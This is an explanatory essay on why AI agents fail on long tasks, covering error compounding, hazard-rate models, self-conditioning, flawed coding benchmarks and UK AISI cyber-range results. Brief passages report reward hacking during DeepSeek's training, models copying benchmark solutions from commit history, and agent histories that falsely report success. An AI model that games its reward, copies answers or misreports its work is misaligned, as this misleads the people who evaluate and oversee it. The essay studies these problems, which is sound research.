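Longer reasoning within one attempt can also be less accurate. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) had R1 attempt each AIME 2024 problem 50 times and grouped the chains of thought by length. For many problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. When they gave R1 pairs of numbers to multiply, it always succeeded if both numbers had up to six digits, and almost always failed beyond twelve. Between seven and eleven digits, accuracy again peaked at a moderate chain-of-thought length.

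Marjanović and colleagues suggest two explanations for the decline. R1 may start with a wrong approach and keep trying variations of it until it gives up, or it may find the right answer, reject it on checking and settle on another. In the first case, the wrong approach causes both the length and the failure, so stopping R1 earlier would not have produced a right answer. They warn against reading their results as evidence against test-time compute. They found similar peaks in two other models with visible reasoning, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

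The researchers also cut off R1's reasoning at various limits on GSM8K's school maths problems and made it answer immediately. Without a limit, R1 wrote 1,388 tokens on average. Nearly half could be removed with little loss of accuracy, so much of what R1 wrote on easy problems was unnecessary.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that longer reasoning can itself do harm, because it varied how much models reasoned about the same questions. In one type of question, someone has an apple and an orange, and the model must say how many fruits they have, but the question also includes an irrelevant probability about the variety of the apple. Claude models were more likely to use the irrelevant detail in their answer when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's models resisted such distractions better but were more likely to mistake a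 question for a famous problem that it only resembled. The researchers designed these tasks to expose failures, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not show how often longer reasoning harms current models in ordinary use.

### Training for work without an automatic check

A program can check a sum but not whether a legal memo is persuasive or a treatment plan suits a patient, so DeepSeek trained a reward model to judge answers to general requests. It had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of answers four times, with the two answers in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also matched the lengths of the winning and losing answers overall, so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long answers.

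In the final stage of training, which added this judge, R1's score rose from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval and from 75.6% to 92.3% on ArenaHard, a similar benchmark. These gains probably overstate the improvement in usefulness, because another model judges the answers in both benchmarks, and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's instructions for judges when it made the comparisons.

DeepSeek used the judge for only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 updates because longer training with it led to reward hacking. Guo and colleagues call reinforcement learning an open problem for tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing.

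A rubric narrows the judge's task. Experts, or a model working from an expert's answer, list what a good response should contain and give each item a weight. The judge then decides whether a response meets each item. If the items are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and a response meets the first and last, its reward is 7/10. GRPO can use these rewards directly. Four responses with rewards of 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 have advantages of +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63, so the model can learn from the comparison even though no response is perfect.

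Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on medical and scientific questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*. On HealthBench, which grades medical answers against rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with rubrics scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's single overall score. Grading with rubrics favours a model trained on them. A rubric also rewards only what its author thought to include, and a model can learn to mention every item without weighing any of them well.

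Wang and colleagues tried rewarding reasoning without judging the answer. Their method sorts the steps of a chain of thought into kinds, such as planning or calculating, and builds a network that links two kinds if one ever directly follows the other. The reward is C/2 + 1/(1 + L), where C measures how tightly the network clusters and L is the average number of links between two kinds. They trained Qwen3-4B on open-ended requests with this reward and report a relative gain of more than 30% on WildBench, where a model grades answers to real user requests.

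The method also worked on mathematics, where the researchers could compare it with a reward for correct answers.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | Average of four maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 64.5% |
| GRPO, reward for correct answers | 46.7% | 71.7% |
| GRPO, reward for structure | 45.8% | 72.2% |

This result is surprising because the structure reward never depends on whether an answer is right. A chain with three kinds of step would get the maximum reward of 1 even if every step were nonsense, as long as each kind appeared directly next to both of the others somewhere in the chain. Qwen3-4B had already learned to reason before this training began, so the reward probably brought out habits it already had. A gain of the same size from rewarding correct answers may likewise not mean that the model learned anything from whether its answers were right.

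Developers can also build simulated environments in which a program can check a model's practical work. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek had an agent create more than 1,800 environments, each with its own data, tools and tasks. One task is to plan a three-day trip whose hotels, restaurants and attractions fit linked budget rules. Finding such a plan takes a long search, but a program can quickly check whether a plan obeys the rules. DeepSeek reported that training on these tasks improved the model on three outside tests of tool use, while training on code and web search alone did not.

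A simulation can also include other people. For example, Trinh et al. trained a small model to ask a simulated colleague for missing information. But a real colleague might answer a vague question, give a wrong answer or get tired of being asked, and a model cannot learn to handle any of this from a simulation that leaves it out.

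## How errors accumulate or get corrected over a long task

A model that gets almost every step right can still fail most long tasks, because one uncorrected mistake may spoil the result. How soon it fails depends on how accurate each step is and what the model does after its first mistake.

### Step accuracy and horizon length

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, its errors are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. It completes two steps with probability p × p, and n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the horizon length at a success rate s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms of both sides:

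n ln(p) = ln(s), so n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors are independent and never corrected, a model with a step accuracy of 0.99 has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or −0.693 / −0.01005). With a step accuracy of 0.999, the length rises to about 693 steps.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | Less than 1 |
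| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a benchmark of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that slow progress on short questions can hide rapid progress on long tasks. By the same formula, however, a model that can complete 693 steps half the time can complete only 10 if it has to succeed 99% of the time.

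### LeCun's argument against autoregressive models

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula to argue that autoregressive language models, meaning those that write token by token, are "doomed". A thread in which he set out the argument, reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, amounts to this:

1. The model writes its answer one token at a time.
2. Each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers.
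3. That probability is the same for every token, and the errors are independent.
4. An answer that has left the set never returns to it.
5. So an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows.
6. Training can make e smaller but cannot make it zero.
7. So training alone will never make these models reliable on long answers.

Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is right. The dispute is over whether real errors are independent and impossible to correct. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

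Even if every premise of the argument held, the length at which a model is likely to fail would still depend on the size of e. In Lee's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically wrote about 27,700 tokens for each 1,000-swap document and got all five right. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the answer, the model would get one such document right about once in a trillion attempts. To have an even chance of getting all five right, it would need an e of about 1 in 200,000. So either errors that could ruin the answer were extremely rare or the model corrected some of them. Many tokens in a chain of thought are also harmless to get wrong, such as a "so" written in place of "therefore".

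Agent runs offer a more direct test of whether errors are independent. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. For the software and computer-operation runs, they had a label for every step. The table shows how often a step was wrong, depending on the step before it.

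| Field | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

The errors are clearly not independent, but it doesn't follow that LeCun was too optimistic. At the software rates, an agent would get about 4.8% of its steps wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, about 23% of 30-step runs would contain no mistakes. Because they cluster, about 40% would be free of mistakes, but the remaining runs would contain more of them on average.

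These figures also don't prove that one mistake causes the next, because an agent working on a harder task will make more mistakes throughout. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that changes the earlier mistakes but keeps the task the same.

### What correction is worth

LeCun's fourth premise, that a wrong answer can never become right again, matters most for long tasks. Suppose a model catches and repairs a share c of its errors. Its rate of uncorrected errors is then e(1 − c), and its horizon length is:

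n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e(1 − c))

If a model makes an error in 1% of steps and repairs half of those errors, its 50% horizon doubles from 69 steps to 138. If it repairs 90%, uncorrected errors remain in 0.1% of steps and the horizon is 693 steps, the same as for a model that gets 99.9% of steps right and repairs no errors.

This calculation assumes that checking never introduces errors, but a model that reconsiders its work may also replace a correct step with a wrong one. If it repairs 90% of its errors but spoils 1% of its correct steps, wrong steps make up 1.09% of the total (0.1% left unrepaired plus 0.99% newly spoiled). The horizon falls to 63 steps, slightly worse than with no checking. When most steps are right, spoiling even a small share of them can cancel the benefit of checking.

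That may be why models have had trouble correcting themselves without outside information. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a widely cited finding that such self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. It also describes the "Error Depth Hypothesis" that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are especially bad at finding. If this hypothesis proves correct, stronger models could need outside checks more for the errors they still make.

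In Rahman and colleagues' runs, outside information made a large difference to whether agents recovered from mistakes. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5%. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught it in only about one run in seven. Software agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes in their own reasoning but still solved 72% of the tasks, because a failing test or error message often exposed what they had missed. Agents operating a computer usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they had less feedback on whether a fix had worked.

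*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), an earlier study by the AI-testing organisation METR, found a similar weakness. It compared failed runs of an early GPT-4 with those of a later model. The later model was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating a failed action, but agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback.

A second model could check the work, but current models do this poorly. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, and the best found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Repairing an error doesn't always require finding the step where it began, but these figures give little reason to assume a 90% repair rate. A small model that the researchers trained for this purpose did better. When it chose among an agent's several attempts at each task on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark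 of work done by typing commands, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

Coveney and Succi (2025) are as pessimistic as LeCun. In *The wall confronting large language models*, they argue that the accuracy of language models improves so slowly with scale that making them reliable enough for science is intractable. But an agent that runs tests can correct more of the model's errors, even if the model makes as many as before. If they are right, the slow improvement would limit a model working alone more than one whose work is checked well.

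### Planning, execution and self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes cause more mistakes. They distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying out those steps). To test execution alone, they gave models the plan and all the necessary facts.

The task is to keep a running sum. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds that number to the total. If the first three words are "apple" (35), "river" (−12) and "chair" (60), the correct totals are 35, 23 and 83.

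The researchers first tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion weights, without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge. Within 15 turns, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. By the formula, that corresponds to an average step accuracy of about 95.5%.

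The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so the decline was not simply due to earlier mistakes carried forward.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because of self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes because its context contains its own earlier ones. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's previous answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, the smaller models were still less accurate than on the first turn, so length was partly responsible. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, even though the conversation stayed the same length.

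Very large models without reasoning training, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors, but still got worse when it contained them. This is consistent with pretraining, which teaches models to predict how a text is likely to continue. A likely continuation of a series of wrong sums is another wrong sum, and a larger model may even be better at picking up that pattern.

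With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce right answers instead of likely continuations. Another possibility is that the models handled each turn separately, because the software removed their earlier chains of thought and the new ones did not refer back to previous answers.

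Other remedies were less effective. Telling models to check their previous total helped Gemma models early on, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. The thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made mistakes in the check itself. Removing all but the most recent turns from the context helped a great deal, but only because a running sum requires nothing older than the last total.

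The researchers also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, managed more than about six words. The reasoning models did far better. The last column of the table shows the step accuracy each result would require, calculated with the formula.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied step accuracy |
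|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 went 18 times as far as Gemini 2.5 Pro with an implied advantage of less than 0.2 percentage points per step, which illustrates the paper's main argument. The last column is only a rough guide, because a model can add numbers in groups, so the steps need not all depend on each other. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with matrix multiplication, which is harder to do in parallel. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, and reasoning again helped substantially.

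The researchers acknowledge that success on a running sum is necessary for long work but far from sufficient. The task has one correct plan and few possible actions, and it gives no credit for repairing an early mistake. They also read failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though those estimates depend on how they interpreted each failure. All the models they tested now have successors, and they tested the protective effect of thinking only on Qwen3.

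### Errors in the text and errors in the world

Later experiments support the view that earlier mistakes harm later steps. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B work through a ledger of 400 records and number each one, with thinking turned off. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval changed one of its previous numbers to be ten too high, the model continued from the false number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. It still added one correctly at each step, but the count stayed wrong. When it was given a reminder of the true count before each message, it returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

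Accuracy also changed at different rates for different kinds of step, which a single value of p would not show. Mistakes in recognising repeated records rose from about 0.2% of steps in the first half of the task to 1.1% in the second, while accuracy on the simple processing of each record stayed roughly stable.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) found that wrong answers earlier in a conversation could steer models away from answers they had initially given with confidence. Its tests included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is a reason not to assume that newer models are immune.

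Clean histories helped in the running-sum task, where a wrong total existed only in the text and correcting the text removed the error completely. An agent's mistakes may also have changed a file or a database, and deleting them from the history does not undo those changes. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when the history is clean but the error remains in the file or database.

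In one experiment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took over 319 unfinished tasks in which an agent had entered a wrong value, for example in a weekly plan. The wrong value stayed in place, and only the history changed. The table shows the share of the next few entries that the new model got right.

| History given to the new model | Entries right |
|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake | 50% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |
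| Original, plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Original, plus a note explaining the mistake and giving the right value | 66% |

Both the rewritten history and the useful note contain the right value, so seeing that value was not enough. A model that reads that the work is done has less reason to go back and do it. The note also differed from the rewritten history in its position and apparent author, and most runs reached the 24-step limit, so these figures do not isolate the effect of honesty.

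In a second test, the researchers varied whether a database entry had gone through and whether the history reported success. When the entry had failed, the task completion rate was 45% if the history reported the failure and 28% if it falsely reported success. When the entry had gone through, the rate was 49% if the history reported success and 38% if it falsely reported failure. Compaction could therefore do harm if the summary leaves out a mistake that still needs repair.

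### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers gave models larger and larger puzzles, comparing reasoning models with similar models that did not reason at length, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did about as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero. The researchers concluded that reasoning delays this collapse but does not remove the underlying limitation.

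One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number. The table shows the chance of finishing for an imaginary model that knows the method and makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
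|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This model's ability never changes, but its success rate collapses as five disks are added. A sudden collapse is therefore poor evidence of a sudden failure to reason. Sinha and colleagues interpret Apple's results this way because the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong.

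*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also objects that models can run out of room to write the answer. For example, at ten tokens a move, a puzzle with 15 disks would take more than 300,000 tokens. Its other objection is that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so a model would score zero whatever it wrote. One of the reply's authors credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, which is a reason to check the argument, but anyone can verify that a puzzle is impossible.

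These objections do not explain every failure. An output limit matters only when the answer comes close to it, and a puzzle with a short solution can still be hard to plan. The reply itself says that solution length is a poor guide to difficulty. It recommends accepting answers in other forms, to separate knowing the method from carrying it out. For example, a model could write a short program that prints the moves.

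When a model fails at a task that needs 1,000 correct moves, the remedy depends on whether it failed at planning or execution. A model that knows the method can use a program to make the moves, as Lee's models did with the room swaps, but this doesn't help a model that cannot find the method.

### The half-life of an agent

Most real tasks have no obvious number of steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length in the time that a skilled person would need. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of such work, provided it has not failed already. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, this chance is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls the way a radioactive substance decays:

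S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, and T is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

Ord tested this on METR's data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks of 59 minutes. With a constant hazard, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 19 minutes, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Across several models, the constant-hazard curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were not good at recovering from mistakes.

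People did better on long tasks than they would have with a constant hazard. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so they should have succeeded less than 1% of the time on 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long. They actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord gives the predicted figure as 6.25%, but that is the figure for six-hour tasks.) People may be better at correcting mistakes, or the average may have combined people of very different ability.

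METR's figures for agents also deviated from the prediction. Their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

The number λ sets the time scale. The hazard stays constant during the task if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k were around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. METR's ratios of four to six correspond to values of k between about 0.8 and 0.6, which agree reasonably well with the estimates for agents.

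The choice of curve matters most for work that has to be reliable. If an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour, its 99% horizon is about 52 seconds under a constant hazard and about three seconds with k = 0.6. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the new one but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, and he calls such horizons deeply uncertain.

The hazard can also appear to fall because tasks differ in difficulty, even if the agent doesn't become less likely to fail as it works. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 100 minutes on the other half, with a constant hazard in each. It would succeed on 72% of 10-minute tasks, 25% of 100-minute tasks and 12.5% of 200-minute tasks. Success falls steeply at first and then more slowly, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind, so the combined hazard falls although it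 is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of this kind cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task, and suggests using repeated runs to learn more. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard rises, a single task can be shorter than two hours and still be as hard as the two one-hour runs. Comparing the success rates for one run and two runs can therefore show whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant.

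Using this method, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. In the first version of the data, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the second version, they did so for three of the five leading models for which Zhao could compare runs made at separate times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the evidence for a rising hazard disappeared for all ten leading models in the second version.

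The results also depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, such as the mix of easy and hard tasks being the same at every length. Even if they hold, a rising hazard could mean either that mistakes build up or that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. To find out which, Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task, with deliberately added errors.

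## Software engineering and cybersecurity: long work that can be tested

Agents recover from mistakes more often when their environment exposes the mistakes. Software engineering and cybersecurity provide plenty of this feedback, because a programmer can run a changed program and a security tester can see whether an attempted break-in worked. Both fields are still hard for a model. A company's code or network is usually too large to take in at once, so an agent sees a small part and has to choose where to look next. It also has to form a hypothesis about what is wrong, test it, and often replace it with another.

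Much of the work in a coding task is looking through the code before changing it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), an announcement from the company that sells the coding agent Devin, compares two of its models on the same coding tasks. The older model took 127 steps on average and made its first real edit after a median of 48. The new one, at its medium effort setting, took an average of 53 steps, made its first real edit after a median of 18, and still scored higher. Cognition says this is because SWE-2 is better at judging which parts of the code matter.

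### From one function to a repository

A simple coding test requires a single function, such as one that takes a list of numbers and returns the largest. The question contains everything the model needs, and the answer takes a few lines. Repairing a real program may also take only a few lines, but the model has to find which part of the program to change.

For example, a user of Django, a toolkit for building websites, reported that it accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django checked usernames against a pattern that ended in `$`, which in Python matches at the end of the text and also just before a final line break. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. Someone who knows Python could make the change in a minute after finding the right file and noticing that the pattern appears there twice.

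This repair is a task in SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each begins with an issue, a user's report of a problem that the project has since fixed. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's files as they were before the fix. It has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen:

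1. Tests that fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. For the Django task, such a test could try a username with a line break at the end.
2. Tests that pass on the original code and should still pass afterwards, such as one that tries an ordinary username.

A patch counts only if it passes every test in both sets.

Some of the original tasks were impossible to solve as written, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. In August 2024, it published 500 approved tasks as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on it for nearly every major model.

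### Two audits by OpenAI

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting those scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
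|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that the issue does not mention | 49 | The tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue |
| Tests check for more than the issue describes | 26 | The original fix dealt with three bugs, and the issue describes one |
| Other | 7 | |

The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress. Part of any further rise could come from models passing tests that a correct patch should fail.

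Models could pass such tests if they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests depended on a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue did not clearly specify. The model's chain of thought mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models from different companies had memorized. All three could reproduce a fix, or the exact wording of an issue, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the Django username fix from the task's ID alone.

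OpenAI is not a neutral judge of this benchmark, because it competes with companies whose models are tested on it. However, anyone can read the tasks and check for the faults, and the research organisation Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced it as harder, more varied and made from code that models had not yet seen. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew this recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by humans counted 200 broken tasks, and engineers counted 249 in a separate review. Some tasks had tests that were too strict or that let incomplete fixes pass, and others had incomplete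 or misleading instructions.

If 30% of the tasks are broken and all of them reject correct work, a model that solved every other task would score only 70%, yet the top score is 80.3%. The engineers named tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, which could explain most of the difference. Copying may also explain some of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from a project's commit history, the record of its past changes.

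One user independently audited the whole benchmark and got a lower figure than OpenAI. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* estimates that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable because their issues are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow. The two audits are compatible, since OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

A project may not want a patch even if it passes sound tests. Its maintainers review proposed changes, known as pull requests or PRs, and either merge them into the code or send them back. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, without knowing who or what had written each one.

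The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower than on the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that pass the tests.

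Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Test scores can hide this difference. Maintainers accepted only a slightly larger share of patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Claude 4 Opus's failures were less serious because it wrote more patches that passed the tests and had only poor code quality as a fault.

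The maintainers ignored missing tests, which favored the models. But each model had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and try again, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR found some sign that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR included only the models that were the best of their time.

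Maintainers also turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. They rated 85% of these patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the disagreements were probably about finishing touches. No automatic test could match every maintainer's decisions when maintainers disagree with each other.

In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed down open-source developers, even though the best models could then complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified. METR says this finding is slightly less surprising if many of the patches that passed still needed correction by a person.

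### Stricter coding benchmarks

Cognition's FrontierCode is meant to score code by the maintainers' standards. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers spent over 40 hours each writing its tasks. Each task has a rubric, written by a maintainer of the project, that covers whether the change works and whether it damages anything else.

The table gives results that Cognition published in September 2026. It includes an older and a newer version of Terminal-Bench, which tests work done by typing commands. Cognition sells SWE-2 and made FrontierCode, so these are a vendor's figures.

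| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.9% | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% | 88.8% | 37.3% |

SWE-2 is first on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where all four models are within four points of each other, but last on Terminal-Bench 4, where it scores less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra. A company has little reason to publish such a poor result unless it is true, so the Terminal-Bench 4 result deserves more trust than the rest of the table.

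Task length alone does not explain SWE-2's low score on the newer benchmark. If each newer task were like five older tasks in a row, GPT-6 Astra would complete about 59% of them (0.899⁵), which is close to its actual score. SWE-2 would complete about 69% (0.928⁵), but it scored 27.3%. This calculation is rough because tasks differ in difficulty, but the gap is large. Either the newer tasks require something that the older ones do not, or SWE-2's training had prepared it unusually well for the older ones. A buyer could not have predicted SWE-2's low score from Terminal-Bench 2.1 alone.

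OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to the two models with the highest scores on Terminal-Bench 4.

### Security puzzles and a simulated network

A model can answer a cybersecurity quiz question, such as what a firewall does, from recall. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model has to find and use a weakness in a practice system to read a hidden piece of text, called the flag. A program can check whether the text the model reports matches the flag.

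The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has more than 90 such tasks. They range from ones suited to a technical person with no security training to ones that normally require at least ten years' experience. No model could complete a task at the hardest level before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, succeeded in 73% of attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

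A real attack on a company involves many steps across many machines, so it can't be simulated by a puzzle that tests one skill at a time. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that the institute began building its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic to assess advanced models. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must take full control of it through a sequence of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

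| Model | Full completions | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | – |

The first GPT-5.5 result comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In the same tests, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on expert puzzles, 71.4% against 68.6%. Each model had only ten attempts at the range, so a difference of one or two completions could easily be due to chance.

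If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model with a 96.3% chance of completing each step would finish three runs in ten, and one with a 98.4% chance would finish six in ten.

Skill at narrow tasks does not fully predict how far a model gets on the range. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares commercial models with models whose weights anyone can download. GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model at the time, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks at every level of difficulty. On the range, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, getting only about as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell behind the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

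AISI warns that a stall could mean either that these models had the skills but could not sustain a long plan, or that one particular step was beyond them. It treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has so few of them. A fair test would start the model just after the step where it stopped. If the model then carried on, that step was the obstacle.

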